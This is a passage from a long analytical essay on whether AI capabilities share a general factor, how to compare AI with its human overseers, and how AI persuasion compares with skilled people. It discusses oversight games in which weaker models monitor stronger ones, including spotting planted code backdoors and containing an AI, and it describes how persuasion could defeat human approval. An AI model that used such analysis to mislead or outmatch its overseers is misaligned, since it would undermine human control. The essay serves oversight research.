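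Krakauer tracked the general factor over time. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the next period, and 64% after September 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. The decline could mean that AI abilities are becoming less correlated, but the last figure comes from four models, and Krakauer says that such a small sample cannot confirm it. Zhu's 96 configurations from 2026 are better evidence about recent models, and one factor still dominated among them.

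### The deep and contingent worlds

Burnham described two worlds that could produce all of these results. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities that developers have to improve separately, which they do because customers want models that can do many things.

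AI abilities have sometimes risen separately and sometimes together. AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, was superhuman at go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks without having been trained for them.

Suppose an older model and a newer one take three tests, and developers have trained for only the first two.

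| | Maths | Coding | Untrained skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep world, older model | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Deep world, newer model | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Contingent world, older model | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Contingent world, newer model | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The two worlds differ only in the last column. Their maths and coding columns are identical, so any analysis of those columns would find one general factor. Developers with more money and better methods train harder for every well-known benchmark, so their models score higher on all of them whether or not the skills are linked. Krakauer similarly argues that the comparison with human testing is limited, because people who take intelligence tests are roughly independent of one another, whereas each AI model is an attempt to improve on earlier ones, most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers know which tests are coming.

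Burnham took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. He thought developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be better evidence, though he allowed that this training could still carry over well to other tasks. The data also fit a mixture of the two worlds, in which some improvement is general and developers have to pay for the rest skill by skill.

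People who rely on restraints would need different precautions in the two worlds. In the deep world, persuasion or deception would improve without anyone working on it, so a developer would be right to treat a rising general score as a warning about both. In the contingent world, the general score would be a poor guide to skills outside the training programme, and developers would learn more by looking at what they had trained for. Related skills could still improve unexpectedly. Hacking draws on much of the same knowledge as programming, which developers train heavily, so it could advance quickly even if nobody had set out to teach it.

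### What the benchmarks leave out

None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks tests persuasion. Two involve a conversation with a simulated customer, but they score whether the model completed a task according to company policy. Kearns's 19 tasks include recognising sarcasm and recommending films, and he notes that they don't assess safety. Krakauer's main comparisons use tests of general knowledge, maths, coding and science. Epoch AI's categories are maths, coding, reasoning and a catch-all category.

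Most of these tests also have answers that a program can check. Developers can easily train on such tasks because they can automatically reward the model whenever it is right, so the deep and contingent worlds are hardest to tell apart on these tasks. Persuading a particular person to approve a risky action has no answer that a program can check, so high correlations between existing benchmarks and a large first factor are not good evidence about that ability.

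Burnham's proposed test follows from the last column of the table. Researchers would find an unusual skill, build a benchmark for it that no model had seen in training, and check whether scores correlate with general capability. He saw two obstacles. Outsiders do not know what models were trained on, so they cannot be sure which skills are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract attention, which would make the contingent world look more likely than it is.

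Haznitrama and colleagues come close to running such a test. They adapted three psychological tests of reasoning, memory and mental flexibility and gave them to ten models. The combined result correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, as we would expect in the deep world. But on one part, puzzles in which the model completes a pattern of images, the correlation was 0.09. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The puzzles also came from a public collection, so developers could have trained on them.

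A more informative study would add persuasion to a design like Zhu's. Researchers would choose models released within a few months of one another, give them several persuasion tests with human participants, and try to predict the results from a general score based only on the other benchmarks. If that score explained about 77% of the variation, as it did for the work benchmarks, it would be a useful warning sign for persuasion. If it explained almost nothing, each skill would need its own test. The study would need dozens of models, because a handful gives intervals as wide as the one for the image puzzles.

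Even then, a strong correlation might only mean that the same developers had also trained for persuasion. An experiment could avoid this problem by training a copy of a model further on a single skill, such as coding, and then testing both versions on skills as far from coding as possible. Because the two versions would otherwise be the same, any gain in persuasion would have come from the coding training. That gain would be large in the deep world and close to zero in the contingent world.

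## Can an AI and its human overseers be measured on one scale?

The benchmark studies compared AI models with one another, and one general factor explained most of the differences between them. Someone who relies on a restraint needs to compare an AI with the people overseeing it. A general factor among models does not provide that comparison, even if it explains all the differences between the models.

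### Perfect correlation, different dates

Suppose a single number $g$ determines everything a model can do, so that its score on skill $k$ is

$$s_k = a_k + b_k\,g$$

Here $a_k$ is the score on that skill when $g$ is zero, and $b_k$ is the number of points the skill gains for each extra point of $g$. People score $h_k$ on the same skill. The model draws level with them when $a_k + b_k g = h_k$, which happens at

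$$g_k^* = \frac{h_k - a_k}{b_k}$$

Each skill has its own $a_k$, $b_k$ and $h_k$, so each has its own crossing point. Dividing the difference between two crossing points by the yearly growth in $g$ gives the gap in years.

In a made-up case, $g$ grows by 10 a year. The AI's coding score equals $g$, and its planning score equals $5 + 0.5g$. People score 50 at coding and 40 at planning.

| Year | $g$ | AI at coding (people: 50) | AI at planning (people: 40) |
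|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 35 |
| 3 | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 45 |

The two skills correlate perfectly across the five models, but the AI reaches the human level at coding in year 1, when $g$ is 50, and at planning in year 3, when $g$ is 70. Between those years, it is better than people at coding and worse at planning.

The size of the AI's lead also differs between skills. Substituting the crossing point into the first formula gives a lead of $b_k(g - g_k^*)$. In year 4 the AI is 30 points ahead at coding and 5 ahead at planning, so the lead is much smaller for a restraint that depends on planning than for one that depends on coding.

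The correlation between models doesn't show when an AI will catch up with people on each skill, because it doesn't depend on human scores. If people scored 30 at planning, the AI would catch up on both skills in year 1. If they scored 45, it would catch up on planning in year 4. The models' scores, and every factor analysis of them, would be the same in all three cases.

### What a shared scale would require

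All the crossing points coincide only if people's scores lie on the same lines as the models' scores. In the example, a person who scores 50 at coding and 40 at planning matches a model with a $g$ of 50 on coding but a model with a $g$ of 70 on planning. Someone who scored 50 and 30 would match a single model on both, so the capability gap would be one quantity.

Psychologists call this condition *measurement invariance*. A test has it across two groups if people with the same underlying ability have the same chance of each score in either group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have to establish this before they treat an AI's score on a human test as a measure of the human trait. Their measurement model uses the same straight line, with a starting level and a slope for each question plus some noise, and invariance means that all three are the same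 for people and for language models.

A weaker condition requires only the slopes to match, but that is not enough to describe the difference between a model and a person as a single gap in ability. Suppose people's planning scores follow $15 + 0.5g$, where $g$ is ability, while models' scores follow $5 + 0.5g$. A person with an ability of 50 scores 40, and a model needs an ability of 70 to get the same score.

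Sühr and colleagues compare the misuse of human tests on AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead. Their example is a personality test, which behaved differently in language models than in people. This is weaker evidence about tests of ability, because maths problems have right answers, unlike questions about shyness.

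Two other sources suggest that the condition also fails for abilities. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) grouped benchmarks by how similarly they ranked models, and found that abilities people regard as alike, such as reasoning about a text and common-sense reasoning, did not necessarily fall in the same group. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that people have one common axis of ability and language models have another, and that the two correlate poorly. On this account, people and models each have a real general factor, and the jagged profile comes from the mismatch between the two factors.

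Invariance matters much less for claims about performance on a task, which are usually what an overseer needs, than for claims about a shared trait such as intelligence. If an AI finds more of the flaws in a set of programs than the engineers do, it is better at finding those flaws, whether or not it uses the same underlying ability.

### People on the models' scale

Some researchers have put people on the same scale as AI models anyway. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI now builds from 41 benchmarks, scores only models. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people to the same calculation, treating each group as another model and using human scores from published studies.

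| Human group | Place on the scale | When the best AI models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human (mostly online crowd workers) | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist (advanced education in another field) | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Nearly reached by 2026 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

These dates all come from one scale and one set of models, yet "AI passes humans" could refer to any time within a span of almost five years. The last date is the least certain. The strongest model in the data was GPT-5, so the forecast leaves out more than a year of releases.

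The researchers got this sensible ordering only after removing eight of the 38 benchmarks. These included tests of common sense and puzzles made of coloured grids, which are easy for people but have been hard for AI. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the domain experts. The method rates a benchmark as difficult if AI models struggle with it, so crowd workers who did well on common-sense questions got credit for a hard test. Experts had mostly taken science tests and got no such credit. When the researchers filled in plausible scores for the tests that experts had never taken, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human.

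Missing data therefore explains only part of the failure. In the index's formula, a test-taker with higher capability scores higher on every benchmark. People from outside the field scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The best model score is about 95%. Graduates in science and engineering scored 98% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, when many models that beat them at GPQA were still far behind. A single capability score cannot rank the graduates correctly against those models on both benchmarks.

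The distances on the scale are also doubtful. The steps from average human to domain expert and from domain expert to top performer are both 1.99 units, but they may not be equally large. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the distances in the Epoch index come from the S-shaped curve that its designers chose, and other curves can fit the scores just as well. Only the order of the models is reliable, so the index cannot show when an AI has become *much* smarter than its overseers.

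### Four scales instead of one

A version with four axes followed in September 2026. It gives every model and every human group four abilities instead of one, and gives each benchmark a weight for each ability. The expected score of test-taker $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$c_b + (1 - c_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4} w_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - D_b\Big)$$

The abilities are $\theta_{mk}$, the weights are $w_{bk}$ and the difficulty is $D_b$. The floor $c_b$ is the score from pure guessing, for example 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options per question. $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve, as in the single-axis index.

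Suppose one test measures only puzzle-solving and another measures only science. A person with a puzzle ability of 1 and a science ability of −1 would beat a model with the opposite abilities on the first test and lose to it on the second. If ability had only one axis, these two results could not both occur.

The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Where the best models stood |
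|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles, including ARC-AGI | Probably above average humans and about level with skilled generalists, but behind experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology, graduate science, hard maths | Above every human group, with a probability of 85% to 95% |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks that a model works through, including software engineering | About level with skilled generalists |
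| Legacy question answering | Older tests, many nearly saturated | Below people, but only on scores from models of mid-2024 or earlier |

If recent trends continue, the best models will match domain experts on fluid intelligence in spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028. They will pass committees of domain experts on agentic capabilities by mid-2027. These projections date from the end of August, just before OpenAI released Astra.

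On this evidence, AI models have been ahead of experts at science questions since 2023 and may stay behind them at abstract puzzles until 2027. The science lead is narrower than it sounds because the tests mostly measure recall across a whole field. On one set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 81% and specialists with doctorates scored 43%, but knowing more chemistry facts doesn't necessarily make the model better at research.

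The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the fitting far better than a single-axis version fitted to the same data. It improved the log score, a standard measure of predictive accuracy, by about 1,000 points, with a standard error of 33. This is the most direct evidence here that people and models don't fit on one scale together, although earlier analyses found that one scale works well for models alone.

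The positions of the human groups are much less certain than that result. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so few scores, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of axes, so the researchers had to add two assumptions to get a single set. One is that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. The other fixes much of the human ranking in advance, for example by requiring a domain expert to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis. The ranking of experts above generalists is therefore an assumption rather than a finding.

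Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently while fitting the scores equally well. Those four placed people much lower on agentic capabilities, so AI would soon surpass every human group. They also placed people higher on fluid intelligence, with the best models still below the average human. An overseer's conclusion about whether current AI has passed skilled people at long tasks would therefore depend on which set of runs they used.

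### An index of unevenness

Researchers at Google DeepMind took a different approach in January 2026 and tried to measure the unevenness itself. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start by restating each score in units of human variation. If people average $\mu_i$ on task $i$ with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $\sigma_i$, a model that scores $x_i$ gets

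$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They then cut off any value above 3 or below −3, so that one extreme result cannot swamp the rest. The *jaggedness index* $J$ is the standard deviation of these values across $N$ tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar z)^2}$$

The worked example compares two Google models on two tasks. The first is AIME 2025, an invitational maths contest for American school students, on which contestants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. The second is ARC-AGI, on which people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

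| | Maths score | Maths $z$ | Puzzle score | Puzzle $z$ | Average $z$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two $z$ values, which for Gemini 2.5 Pro is half of 3.01. Gemini 3 Pro improved a little at maths and a lot at the puzzles, so its average rose and its index fell by 0.6. Morris and colleagues say that Gemini's abilities became smoother in this simplified case, and that they chose the two tasks to illustrate the method. The result is weak evidence about Gemini's other abilities, and adding a third task could reverse it.

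The maths contest is also limited to students who qualify, while the puzzle average comes from a broader group. If the maths results were compared with those of ordinary adults, both models would be much further above the average, and the index would be higher.

The index measures only the spread of a model's scores across skills, so a model that is two standard deviations below people at everything and a model that is two standard deviations above people at everything both have an index of 0. Because the index cuts off $z$ values at 3, a model with values of 4 and 40 gets the same index as one with 3 and 3. The index can therefore be 0 even when a model's lead over people is much larger in one skill than in another.

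Even together, the average and the index can leave out information an overseer needs. These two made-up models have the same average and the same index.

| | Hacking | Persuasion | Planning | Biology | Average $z$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.30 |
| Model B | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.30 |

Model A is an outstanding hacker and otherwise ordinary. Model B is well above average at three skills and poor at planning. Strict limits on network access might contain Model A but would do less about Model B's persuasion. The full list of $z$ values shows how the models differ, and Morris and colleagues recommend publishing it along with the index.

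### Floor plus spikes

Morris and colleagues describe an AI's abilities as a floor of general competence across all tasks, with spikes where particular skills are far above that level. They expect the floor to give early warning of the spikes, because specialised skills are easier to develop in a system with higher general competence. A biological attack, for instance, requires a combination of reasoning, planning and knowledge of the field, so they think a system with a low floor is less likely to manage one, however high its best spike.

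This combines two of the views of the capability gap. The floor works like a single quantity, and the spikes resemble Sotala's crucial capabilities. Someone tracking only the floor could miss a sudden rise in hacking, and someone tracking only hacking could miss a general improvement that made several dangers more likely at once.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that uneven capabilities could make an AI system more dangerous or less. A system with superhuman coding skill and little common sense might cause an accident because it doesn't anticipate consequences. But a very uneven system might also be safer, because it would need people to cover its weaknesses and could not carry out a long plan alone. They call for research on which effect is stronger but offer no data.

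They also don't test the claim that a rising floor predicts new spikes. Models' benchmark scores are strongly correlated, which gives the claim some support for skills like those in the benchmarks. A floor is also difficult to use in practice because, like the usual definition of superintelligence, it depends on the AI's worst skill, even if that skill has nothing to do with any restraint.

### Which people to compare with

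Any measure of the capability gap needs a human baseline, and published baselines for the same test can differ widely. For the ARC-AGI puzzles, Morris and colleagues used a human average of 64%, while General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists 77% for online crowd workers and 98% for science and engineering graduates. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 75% is above the first figure, slightly below the second and far below the third. Experts' scores on GPQA Diamond also vary, from 81% in one study to 70% in another.

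Some human levels are based on very few people. On the hardest problems in one maths benchmark, the skilled generalist level comes from one doctoral student in computer science. The other human score comes from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whom the single-axis index counted as a top performer and the four-axis version counted as a domain expert.

*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, gives no human pass rate because the rate would depend on how experienced the people were, how long they had and whether anyone reviewed their work first, and there is no standard choice for any of these. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological skills, instead asks developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and how their conditions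 differed from the AI's.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed standard. Researchers at Google DeepMind would test an AI on ten faculties, including reasoning, memory and social cognition, and give the same tests under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The AI's score on each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperforms. This produces a profile of ten scores, whereas a 2007 formula by Shane Legg, one of the paper's co-authors, gave every agent a single score.

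Comparing an AI with a random sample of adults suits questions about general intelligence, but it is a poor way to measure overseers, because a company would not choose the people who guard its most capable model at random. Percentages also don't show how far an AI exceeds the people it outperforms. An AI that outperforms 99% of the sample on social cognition might be slightly better than a good negotiator or far better than any who ever lived.

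### One person, a committee or a team with tools

The capability gap between an advanced AI and its overseer depends on the overseer as well as the AI. For the same AI, the overseer might be one tired employee with a queue of requests to approve, or a group of specialists with days to study a single request.

Committees can look extremely strong, partly because of how researchers score them. On ARC-AGI, a panel of ordinary people scored 98%, the same as graduates, while crowd workers scored 77% individually. The panel got credit for a puzzle if at least two participants solved some part of it within two attempts. If ten people each have an independent 60% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two succeed is 99.8%. This scoring shows what somebody in a group can do, but a real committee also has to recognise which member is right. That is easy for a puzzle whose answer anyone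 can check, and hard for a judgement about whether a proposed action is safe.

Forty specialists and exceptional maths undergraduates, working in teams with internet access, collectively solved 35% of a set of FrontierMath problems in four and a half hours. They would presumably have solved more in a month, so even a group's measured ability depends on how much time it has.

Tools change the comparison in a way that the crossing-point formula can show. Suppose the overseers have a trusted AI assistant with general ability $g_T$, and for each skill they use whichever is better, themselves or the assistant. The team's level at skill $k$ is then the larger of $h_k$ and $a_k + b_k g_T$, and the AI under restraint draws level when

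$$g = \max(g_k^*,\; g_T)$$

In the earlier example, people alone fell behind at coding when $g$ was 50 and at planning when it was 70. With an assistant at 60, the team falls behind at coding when the AI reaches 60, a year later than before, and still falls behind at planning at 70. With an assistant at 80, the team falls behind on both skills when the AI passes 80, because the assistant is better than the people at both and the comparison is between two AI models.

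Treating capability as a single quantity fits best when AI systems do most of the overseeing, because models resemble one another enough to share a scale. But keeping the overseen system in check then depends on whether people can trust the AI overseers, and people may be unable to check the overseers' work in the skills where they most need the help.

Real teams do not always rely on whichever is better at a task, the human or the AI. In the study of management consultants, those who used GPT-4 on a problem designed to mislead it got the right answer less often than those who worked alone. A team that trusts its AI assistant on the wrong tasks can do worse than its members would without it.

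### The same gap in four games

Even when the overseer and the system it oversees are both AI models rated on one general scale, the gap between their ratings does not alone determine which one wins. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this by having weaker models oversee stronger ones in games.

They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their results against one another. If the overseer has a rating of $E_O$ and the model it oversees has a rating of $E_A$, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

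$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_A - E_O)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%. A deficit of 400 points gives 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Each model has a general rating, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. It also has a separate rating for each role in each game. Engels and colleagues proposed that the game rating depends on the general rating $g$ in three stages:

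$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$ the model is too weak to play properly, so small improvements make no difference. Above $g_2$ it already plays as well as anyone can. Between the two, each additional point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of skill at the game.

One test of this used a simple game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever says "21" first wins. Models below a certain rating played badly, and stronger ones improved steadily. The strongest all found the perfect strategy, so greater general ability no longer helped them. Some restraints on AI may resemble this game. If an AI is running on a machine that isn't connected to anything, extra intelligence may not give it any more options.

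The slope $\alpha$ determines how much of a general gap carries over into a game. If both sides are in the middle stage and follow the same line, a general gap of 400 points has these effects.

| Slope $\alpha$ | Gap in the game | Overseer's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 24% |
| 1 | 400 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 600 | 3% |

In the actual games, overseers and the models they oversaw followed different lines, and the slopes and starting levels varied a good deal between games. Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the stronger model was 400 general points ahead.

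| Game | The overseer's task | Which role gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden opponent in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault planted in a program | The model it oversees | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain a fictional AI in a narrated scenario | Overseer | 9.4% |

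Debate has by far the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but this is barely better than chance, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other three games, so a 10% success rate there may reflect more real skill than 51.7% does in debate. Comparing oversight methods by success rate therefore requires knowing how often chance alone would succeed.

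Different slopes also mean that the same general gap can become easier or harder to manage as AI improves. Suppose an overseer is 300 points behind in some game and has a 15% chance of winning. Both sides then gain 400 general points, so the general gap stays the same. If the overseer's role gains one game point for each general point and the opposing role gains half a point, the deficit shrinks to 100 and the chance rises to 36%. If the slopes are reversed, the deficit grows to 500 and the chance falls to 5%.

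The study's success rates are estimated from straight-line fits, not measured directly. They also assume a chain of overseers, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one that then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every link has to succeed, and the calculation picks the number of links that gives the best overall chance. The models date from early 2025 or before, and researchers assigned their roles, so the games may not predict how a model would act of its own accord. No humans served as overseers. The study is evidence that the same gap in general capability can mean different odds of successful oversight, but it does not give the odds for any human team.

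### Measuring each side against the task

Using a general score to compare an AI with its overseers requires two uncertain inferences, from the score to a skill and from the skill to an outcome. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) suggest a more direct method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much a question demands of a particular ability or kind of knowledge, from 0 for none to 5 or more. For example, a question about where a character will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic.

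The researchers used a language model to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks, then used 15 models' answers to work out what level of each demand a model could handle. In their example, a system with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities will probably fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. It falls short on the second ability, and its surplus on the third does not make up for this. Predictions based on the rubrics were better than those of other methods, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

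The levels are defined by the questions, so unlike the results of a factor analysis, they do not depend on which other models researchers tested. In principle, people could be rated in the same way. Researchers could then list the abilities a given restraint requires of a human approver and the abilities an AI would need to defeat it, and compare each side with its own list, without deciding whether the AI was smarter overall.

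However, the rubrics describe questions that stay the same whoever answers them, while the difficulty of oversight often depends on the AI being overseen. Misleading proposals are harder to spot when the AI is better at misleading people, so the level an overseer needs rises with the AI's skill. For restraints that rest on human judgement, the only way to find that level is to test people against the AI.

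## How AI persuasion compares with skilled humans

Monitoring and human approval depend on people's judgement, so an AI that is good at changing minds could defeat both without any technical skill. Persuasion is also easier to compare between AI and humans than most abilities, because researchers can give an AI and a skilled person the same listeners and measure which one changes their views more.

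In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. They forecast that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They were most confident that it would not outperform teams of people using simple automated tools.

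Machines beat people easily at chess because it rewards fast calculation, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought few real tasks do. Many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning chance limits how well anyone can do, and they believed people were already close to that limit in persuasion. If so, an AI could surpass all its overseers at maths and still be no better than a good salesperson at getting a bad request approved. They thought AI would be much easier to control in that case.

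### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. The 6,923 participants, recruited online, held 18,978 typed conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, the partner argued for one of ten positions on UK policy. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

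The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The experts could research their issues in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

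In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points more than the neutral chat did. The table shows their lead over the experts.

| Human persuaders | What the researchers measured | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Opinion on a policy | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | Opinion on a policy | 4.1 |
| Canvassers | Opinion on a policy | 5.9 |
| Canvassers | Share of a £1 bonus given to charity | 14.7 |

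Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, which the canvassers' firm had raised money for over seven years. Compared with people who had the neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

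The AI's advantage seems to come from how much material it can supply. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims predicted 75%.

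Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who re-rated the same policies five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared for both.

### What remains of the forecast

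These experiments weaken the reasoning behind the forecast more than the forecast itself. An AI was much more persuasive than trained people when typing to the same kind of listener, so the trained people were not near the limit of what typed persuasion can achieve. Speed also mattered a good deal in this task, although Narayanan and Kapoor thought it mattered in few real tasks.

But the forecast was about acts against a person's own interest. Agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice, and giving away part of a £1 bonus requires very little. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised an earlier test, in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate anyway. The same objection applies to the new donation result, so it doesn't count against them either. They do not appear to have replied to the study.

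The study also did not test teams with tools. Each persuader worked alone and could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer. These rules were reasonable because they kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a team with prepared paragraphs might have closed some of the gap.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, called the results "definitive". Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model, and he wrote this in June, before the follow-up. "Definitive" fits typed conversations between strangers about politics and charity, but it would be too strong for persuasion in general.

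*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that evidence is already proving the forecast wrong. It cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates. It also cites cases in which people came to serious harm after long exchanges with chatbots. The debates have the same weakness as the policy conversations, because participants lost nothing by changing their minds. The cases of harm involve people acting against their own interests, but they don't show what a trained human could have done with the same person over the same weeks.

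The forecast is also hard to refute as worded. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human limitations, such as limited patience in persuasion. If slow typing also counts as a minor limitation, the AI's lead over the debaters doesn't refute the forecast. But an overseer still has to deal with the AI's speed, which is part of what makes it persuasive.

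### Does persuasion improve with general ability?

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), provides the best evidence on whether models become more persuasive as their general ability increases. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions separately.

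Size here means the computing power used in pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In post-training, the later stage, developers shape how the model behaves. For their own post-training, the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

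| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the computing power, models with identical post-training | 1.83 |
| Ten times the computing power, models post-trained by their developers | 0.32 (could be zero) |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.50 |
| Reward model, openly available models | 2.32 |
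| Reward model, developers' finished models | 0.63 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |

Among models with the same post-training, larger ones were reliably more persuasive, which fits the view that abilities share a cause. But GPT-4o's newer post-training added 3.50 points. On the study's fitted line, each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.59 points, so getting the same gain from size alone would take about 160 times the computing power (3.50 ÷ 1.59 is 2.2 tenfold increases). Instructing the model to use evidence required no extra training and added more than a tenfold increase in computing power did.

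In the study, applying the reward model to a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9. That was at least as good as the older GPT-4o, a far larger model. Targeted training can apparently make an AI with modest general ability a strong persuader, so general scores may not show how persuasive a model is. This is much what one would expect from Sotala's account of crucial capabilities.

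However, computing power is not the same as general ability. The post-training that made GPT-4o more persuasive may also have improved its other skills, and the study did not compare persuasion with benchmark scores. It therefore shows that size is a poor guide to persuasion among finished models, but not whether an index such as Epoch AI's would be a better one.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, offer a partial check with newer models. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and tested seven models on two American policy questions, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. The comparison favours the chatbots because participants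 could not interact with the video.

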